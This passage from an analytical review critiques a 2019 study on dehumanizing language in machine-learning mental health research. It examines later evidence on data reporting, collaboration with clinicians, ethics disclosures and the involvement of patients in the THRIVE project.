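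Granello and Gibbs measured answers to a questionnaire, not how people behave. The two phrases may also make readers think of different people. "The mentally ill" might suggest someone in a psychiatric hospital, while "people with mental illnesses" might include a colleague with mild depression. In that case, readers could be equally tolerant of any given person and still answer differently depending on the phrase.

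The result also applies to little of the vocabulary in the corpus, since only two of the 55 papers used "mentally ill". The argument about dehumanization depends more on words such as "user", "sample" and "positive", which the experiment did not test. The experiment supports the advice to avoid a few stigmatizing labels, but researchers would need to repeat it with machine learning terms before drawing conclusions about other words.

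People also disagree about which words are respectful. Chancellor and colleagues report that mental health advocates have moved away from "neurotypical" as well as "normal". But autistic activists popularized "neurotypical" so that they could refer to other people without calling them normal. Person-first language, such as "a person with schizophrenia", is also disputed. Many autistic and deaf people prefer "autistic person" or "deaf person" because they consider autism or deafness part of who they are. Researchers therefore can't settle the question by choosing one wording for everyone.

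Chancellor and colleagues don't entirely follow their own advice. They criticize "sufferers" because it replaces a person's identity with a disorder, but they write of "eating disorder sufferers" when they complain that researchers describe such people as exclusively female. They also repeatedly use "suffer from", which many guides for journalists discourage. The inconsistency is small, but it counts against their method. Nobody would conclude from these phrases that they distance themselves from people with eating disorders, and they should be just as cautious when they interpret other researchers' wording.

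### The objection that all science abstracts

A computer scientist could answer that every science simplifies what it studies, and that if simplifying dehumanizes people, so does most medical research. An epidemiologist who counts deaths, for example, leaves out nearly everything about the people who died, but the count may still save lives.

Chancellor and colleagues accept much of this. They call abstraction an important scientific tool and do not want researchers to give up machine learning. They also reject a list of correct words, because researchers could follow it without thinking about the people concerned, and because other disciplines might feel that outsiders had imposed it on them. They ask researchers to use technical terms only in the parts of a paper that need them.

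This reply avoids the extreme conclusion but doesn't explain when a necessary abstraction becomes dehumanizing. Medicine has the same problem. *Dehumanization in Medicine* calls dehumanization "endemic" in medical practice, and Haslam cites research suggesting that doctors who work with the dying use it to cope with distress. A surgeon may operate better by concentrating on an organ, provided that someone talks to the patient before and after the operation.

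A similar rule would make sense here. Calling someone a "positive example" does no harm while a program is training. But when researchers decide whether to quote a post, share a dataset or tell a clinician that a program detects depression, they need to know who wrote the posts, what those people agreed to and what anyone knows about their health.

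## What the authors recommended and what researchers have done since

Chancellor and colleagues ended the 2019 study with four guidelines: describe people and data so that others can follow the work, build a shared vocabulary with experts in other fields, watch for practices that could harm people, and involve the people whom the research concerns. They offered these to start a conversation, and warned that a project could follow all four and still not be human-centered. Researchers, including two of the authors, have since measured how common several of these practices are, but their figures don't show whether the study influenced those practices.

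### Describing people and data

Readers should be able to tell which word stands for the people in a study and how the researchers turned those people into data. Chancellor and colleagues give two good examples from their corpus. In one paper, researchers defined their term by writing "the Twitter users who participated (hereinafter, the participants)". In another, researchers explained that each post became a row of 93 attributes and a label, and that 459 of these rows made up the training data, so readers can tell that 459 is the number of posts, not people.

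Many later papers are less clear about how many people their data came from. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, 2026) reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024, about two-thirds of which used social media or forum posts. In 122 of the studies (60.7 percent), the researchers did not report the number of people, although in 172 they gave the number of documents, such as posts or clinical notes. The number of people matters scientifically because ten thousand posts by 50 people contain much less information about depression than ten thousand posts by 5,000 people. And if one person's posts are in both the training data and the test data, a program can score well by recognizing the writer.

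Some of these gaps are less serious than they look, because researchers often reuse a shared dataset and readers can look up the number of people in its original description. But Bleuze also found that only 43 studies gave any demographic information, and that in 75 of the 153 studies of English text, the researchers never stated the language. Bleuze did not examine which words researchers used for people, so the review can't show whether they mix discourses less than they used to.

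Data from outside social media would solve only part of the problem. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026), which Chancellor co-wrote, reviews 45 text datasets from sources such as interviews and hospital records. More than half included people's age and gender. But in most of the papers, the researchers did not explain why they had chosen a particular diagnostic tool, and a few teams still relied on what forum users wrote about their own health.

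### Working with clinicians

Chancellor and colleagues advise computer scientists to work with clinicians, medical researchers or social workers, and to allow time to learn each other's terms. In Bleuze's sample, 76 of the 201 studies (37.8 percent) had at least one author with a medical affiliation. Twenty of these had only medical authors. The other 56, or 28 percent of the sample, had the kind of mixed team that the guideline recommends.

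In 17 studies (8.5 percent), the researchers said that trained clinicians had supplied the labels. Medical knowledge informed more studies than that, since 64 used recognized diagnostic criteria or questionnaires. In the other 137, researchers used their own methods, such as keyword searches, or did not explain how they had labeled the data.

Teams without a medical author were more likely to use social media posts. This may be because they are less likely to have access to patients, so it doesn't prove that clinicians steer their colleagues toward better data.

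In *Missed Opportunities for Human-Centered AI Research*, Yoo, Woo and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at one mixed team, which worked on a project called THRIVE. The project had US government funding, and more than 300 patients of a psychiatric hospital donated their social media archives and search histories to it. The team hoped to find early signs of illness and relapse. Yoo and colleagues interviewed eight patients, four AI researchers and four clinical researchers.

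One of the AI researchers described the work with clinicians as "building shared vocabulary". The researchers explained measures such as AUC, which the clinicians did not use in their practice, and moved their results into spreadsheets. The clinicians then tried to connect the results to the treatment of particular patients.

These conversations exposed a weakness in the labels. The team had used hospital stays to class each month of a patient's life as a time of relative health or relative illness, but the clinicians pointed out that people are often somewhere in between. The shared vocabulary helped both groups report this limitation more candidly in their papers, but it did not improve the program's labels.

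### Ethics in published papers

In their guideline on risky practices, Chancellor and colleagues ask researchers to look for possible harm at every stage, not just for stigmatizing words. Their examples include software that infers gender and so leaves out non-binary people, language tools that work less well for women and minorities, and papers that expose private experiences.

Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues (2023) checked papers for 13 ethics disclosures in *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research*. They covered the 75 papers from Chancellor and De Choudhury's 2020 review and 54 more published from 2019 to 2022.

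| Ethics disclosure | Papers (percent of 129) |
|---|---|
| Criteria for including people | 96 |
| Changes to personal data quoted in the paper | 81 |
| Whether the data was public or private | 71 |
| Interaction with the people studied | 53 |
| Possible harms | 50 |
| A separate ethics section | 47 |
| Ethics board | 39 |
| Removal of identifying details from the data | 33 |
| Rules for sharing data | 33 |
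| Consent | 24 |
| Payment | 9 |
| Data storage | 9 |
| Plan to inform the people studied or their communities | 8 |

The three most common disclosures are also details that other scientists need to repeat an experiment. Researchers would have to state their inclusion criteria even if they had never thought about ethics, so the 96 percent figure is weak evidence of their concern for people. The low figures for consent and for informing people are better evidence of how much concern they had, because the machine learning doesn't require researchers to mention either.

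Ajmani and colleagues counted any mention of a practice, however brief, and did not judge whether the researchers had acted well. The 39 percent therefore includes papers in which researchers said they had not sought approval from an ethics board. One is the 2017 schizophrenia study by Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues, who explained that they had used public data and had not interacted with the users. The share of studies with approval must be lower than 39 percent, unless many researchers obtained approval without mentioning it.

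Researchers can also repeat one another's weak arguments. Between 2015 and 2022, several teams wrote that asking social media users for consent might be coercive. This claim reverses the usual purpose of consent, which is to let people refuse, and Ajmani and colleagues found no further justification for it.

Shared datasets create a similar problem. In 47 of the 129 papers, researchers used data that others had collected, and many cited the source without saying how they stored or protected the data. Only one team, Trotzek and colleagues, reported a problem with a popular Reddit dataset called eRisk. Its creators had chosen control users who had posted recently, so a program could identify them by the dates of their posts. After noticing this, Trotzek and colleagues removed the dates to protect the accuracy of the results and informed the organizers.

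### The forecast for 2031

Ajmani and colleagues calculated that the average share of the 13 disclosures in a paper had risen by 2.76 percentage points a year since 2014. They extended that trend in a straight line and estimated that the average paper would contain 75 percent of the disclosures in 2031.

The yearly averages in their review imply a later date. Papers averaged 5.33 disclosures in 2013 and 6.83 in 2021 and 2022, a rise of 1.5 in eight or nine years, or 0.17 to 0.19 a year. At that rate, the field would need another 16 to 18 years to add the 2.92 disclosures required to reach 75 percent. It would get there between about 2037 and 2040, after roughly double the forecast wait.

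The choice of starting year explains the difference. If the average rose by 2.76 points a year from 2014 to 2022, it must have been only about 4 disclosures in 2014, well below the 2013 figure. Ajmani and colleagues averaged the figures over two years to reduce such jumps, but so few papers appeared in the early years that one unusual year can move the forecast by six years or more.

The overall trend also combines practices that moved in opposite directions. The share of papers with rules for sharing data rose from 11 percent in 2013 to 83 percent in 2022, while the share that addressed consent fell from about 15 to 8 percent. Ajmani and colleagues also tracked six disclosures about researchers' dealings with people. In 2013, the paper with the most of these disclosures contained 83 percent of them, but by 2022 the highest share in any paper was 50 percent. The average could therefore reach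 75 percent with little improvement in the practices that Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury cared about most.

### What the THRIVE patients were left out of

Under the heading "Put the Human Back into HCML", Chancellor and colleagues recommend interviews, field studies and participatory methods, in which people help design the systems that will affect them. THRIVE is a useful test of how much careful researchers can achieve without involving people in these ways.

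The project had ethics approval, informed consent and secure storage, which took a year and a half to set up. The researchers could also help patients, which researchers who download public posts usually can't do. When a patient told a staff member that she was thinking of suicide, a research coordinator immediately brought in her nurse practitioner, and the hospital admitted her.

Yet the patients took part only in data collection, not in setting goals, designing the research, analyzing the data or interpreting the results. The only researchers they met were the coordinators. Most of those interviewed said they did not clearly understand the project's purpose. One thought it was about how social media affects mental health. Yoo and colleagues point out that some patients might not have donated their data if they had understood the real aim.

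Nobody had asked the patients about that aim, and their views on it differed. One said a prediction would have helped her, because her parents had not believed she was ill. Another called predicting psychosis "very invasive and potentially traumatizing". One wanted to hear about a prediction before anyone else, and another did not want her doctors to receive it without her consent.

These questions matter in practice because the program will sometimes be wrong. De Choudhury (2025), in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, reports that a program developed with the hospital detected 79 percent of relapses a month ahead but wrongly flagged 29 percent of healthy periods (a specificity of 71 percent). Suppose a relapse followed 100 of every 1,000 periods. The program would flag 79 of those 100 and also 261 of the other 900, so fewer than one alarm in four would be correct.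 If doctors received every alarm, patients could face unnecessary questions or even pressure to enter a hospital.

The interviews also bear on the argument about dehumanization. One patient said of the AI researchers, "I'm just another name and a number to them." The researchers did turn the archives into numbers, but they told the interviewers that the personal content affected them. One called it "really heavy" and described having to step back from knowing that a real person had suffered. Working with abstract data did not make these researchers, at least, indifferent. But four people from one project are not much evidence, and few researchers would admit indifference to an interviewer.

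The patient sample was also limited. Seven of the eight patients were women, and all eight had agreed to both donate their data and be interviewed, so they probably trusted the hospital more than most patients. De Choudhury and the psychiatrist Michael Birnbaum co-wrote the interview study and had also published research from THRIVE. They had little reason to exaggerate the project's faults, which makes the study's criticism of it more credible.

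Yoo and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat patients as experts, as they already treat clinicians, and suggest patient advisory panels. They did not test whether this would produce better programs, but a panel could have told the team before the project began that patients disagreed about who should see a prediction.

### From four guidelines to five practices

Chancellor (2022), in *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, extended this advice to machine learning in general. The article, which she published in its final form in 2023, sets out five practices:

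1. Ask whether machine learning is the right approach at all.
2. Treat the definition of a problem as a position that reflects the researchers' own assumptions.
3. Consider everyone whom a system affects, not only its users.
4. Give other disciplines equal standing, and reward researchers for working with them.
5. Plan for failures in social life as well as errors in the calculations.

Most of these develop ideas from the 2019 study. The third draws on Baumer's criticism of the word "user". Chancellor gives the example of face recognition at an airport, which affects travelers in the background and the people whose photographs served as training data, though neither group uses the system. The fourth extends the advice on shared vocabulary with a call for computer science departments to hire people from other fields.

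The second practice is new, and Chancellor applies it to her own work. She writes that she has sometimes treated mental illness as something a person either has or doesn't, which makes prediction easier but leaves out relapse and recovery. She names a specific choice and its effect, unlike in the 2019 note about "critical insiders".

The option of not building a system now receives much more attention than it did in 2019, when the study briefly remarked that researchers might find machine learning unsuitable. Chancellor now asks first whether a system should be built, and says that communities should be able to refuse one. She describes an idea from her own work, a program to spare content moderators from seeing graphic posts about mental health. The program might help, but it would not improve their pay or other working conditions, and researchers may not have asked the moderators what they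 want. In the final version, *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, she advises computing professionals to look first for a simpler, low-tech solution.

The article lacks a rule for deciding when to stop. Communities rarely agree, and the THRIVE patients didn't. Researchers who want to respect a refusal need to know whose refusal counts, and whether people who want a system may still have it.

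### Citations, use and adoption

Ajmani and colleagues, Chancellor, Yoo and colleagues, and De Choudhury all cite the 2019 study, but Chancellor or De Choudhury wrote or co-wrote each of these works. The citations show that the study's authors kept using their own ideas, which is weaker evidence of influence than use by others would be.

The works also differ in how much they use the study. Ajmani and colleagues cite it once, for concerns about how researchers frame problems. Chancellor cites it when she says that people become "the objects of prediction in a pipeline". Only Yoo and colleagues build new research on it. They take up the concern about the people behind the data and apply the idea of boundary objects to patients' social media archives instead of to published papers. Patients saw an archive as a personal history, AI researchers saw it as material for a model, and clinicians saw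 it as possible health information. Interviews with all three groups support this interpretation.

Two later works state the study's claim about dehumanization less cautiously. Chancellor and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the descriptions of people "may inadvertently risk dehumanization". Yoo and colleagues cite them for how people "are dehumanized" in papers, and De Choudhury writes of representations that are "dehumanizing, as we showed in this research". Neither work contains new evidence about the effects of wording, so the earlier, weaker claim is safer to rely on.

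De Choudhury's chapter is about prediction from social media and does not discuss chatbots, so it does not link the study to research on chatbots for mental health. The guidelines would need some changes to fit that research, because a person who talks to a chatbot is its user and can react to what it produces, whereas most people in the 2019 corpus never knew that a program had classified them.

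Evidence of changed practice is harder to find than citations. THRIVE, which involves clinicians and consenting patients, comes closest to what the guidelines recommend, but it began collecting data in 2018, before the 2019 study appeared. Some conferences now require statements about ethics or social impact, but Chancellor traces the requirement at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to a 2018 blog post from a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. In 2023, Ajmani and colleagues were still calling for formal ways to support ethics disclosures.

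None of the four works that cite the study reports that a journal, funder, regulator or health body has adopted its guidelines. This may be partly because the authors dislike rigid rules, and an editor can't easily check whether a team has "put the human back". But a journal could require researchers to state how many people their data came from, whether those people consented, who labeled the data and what the label measures.
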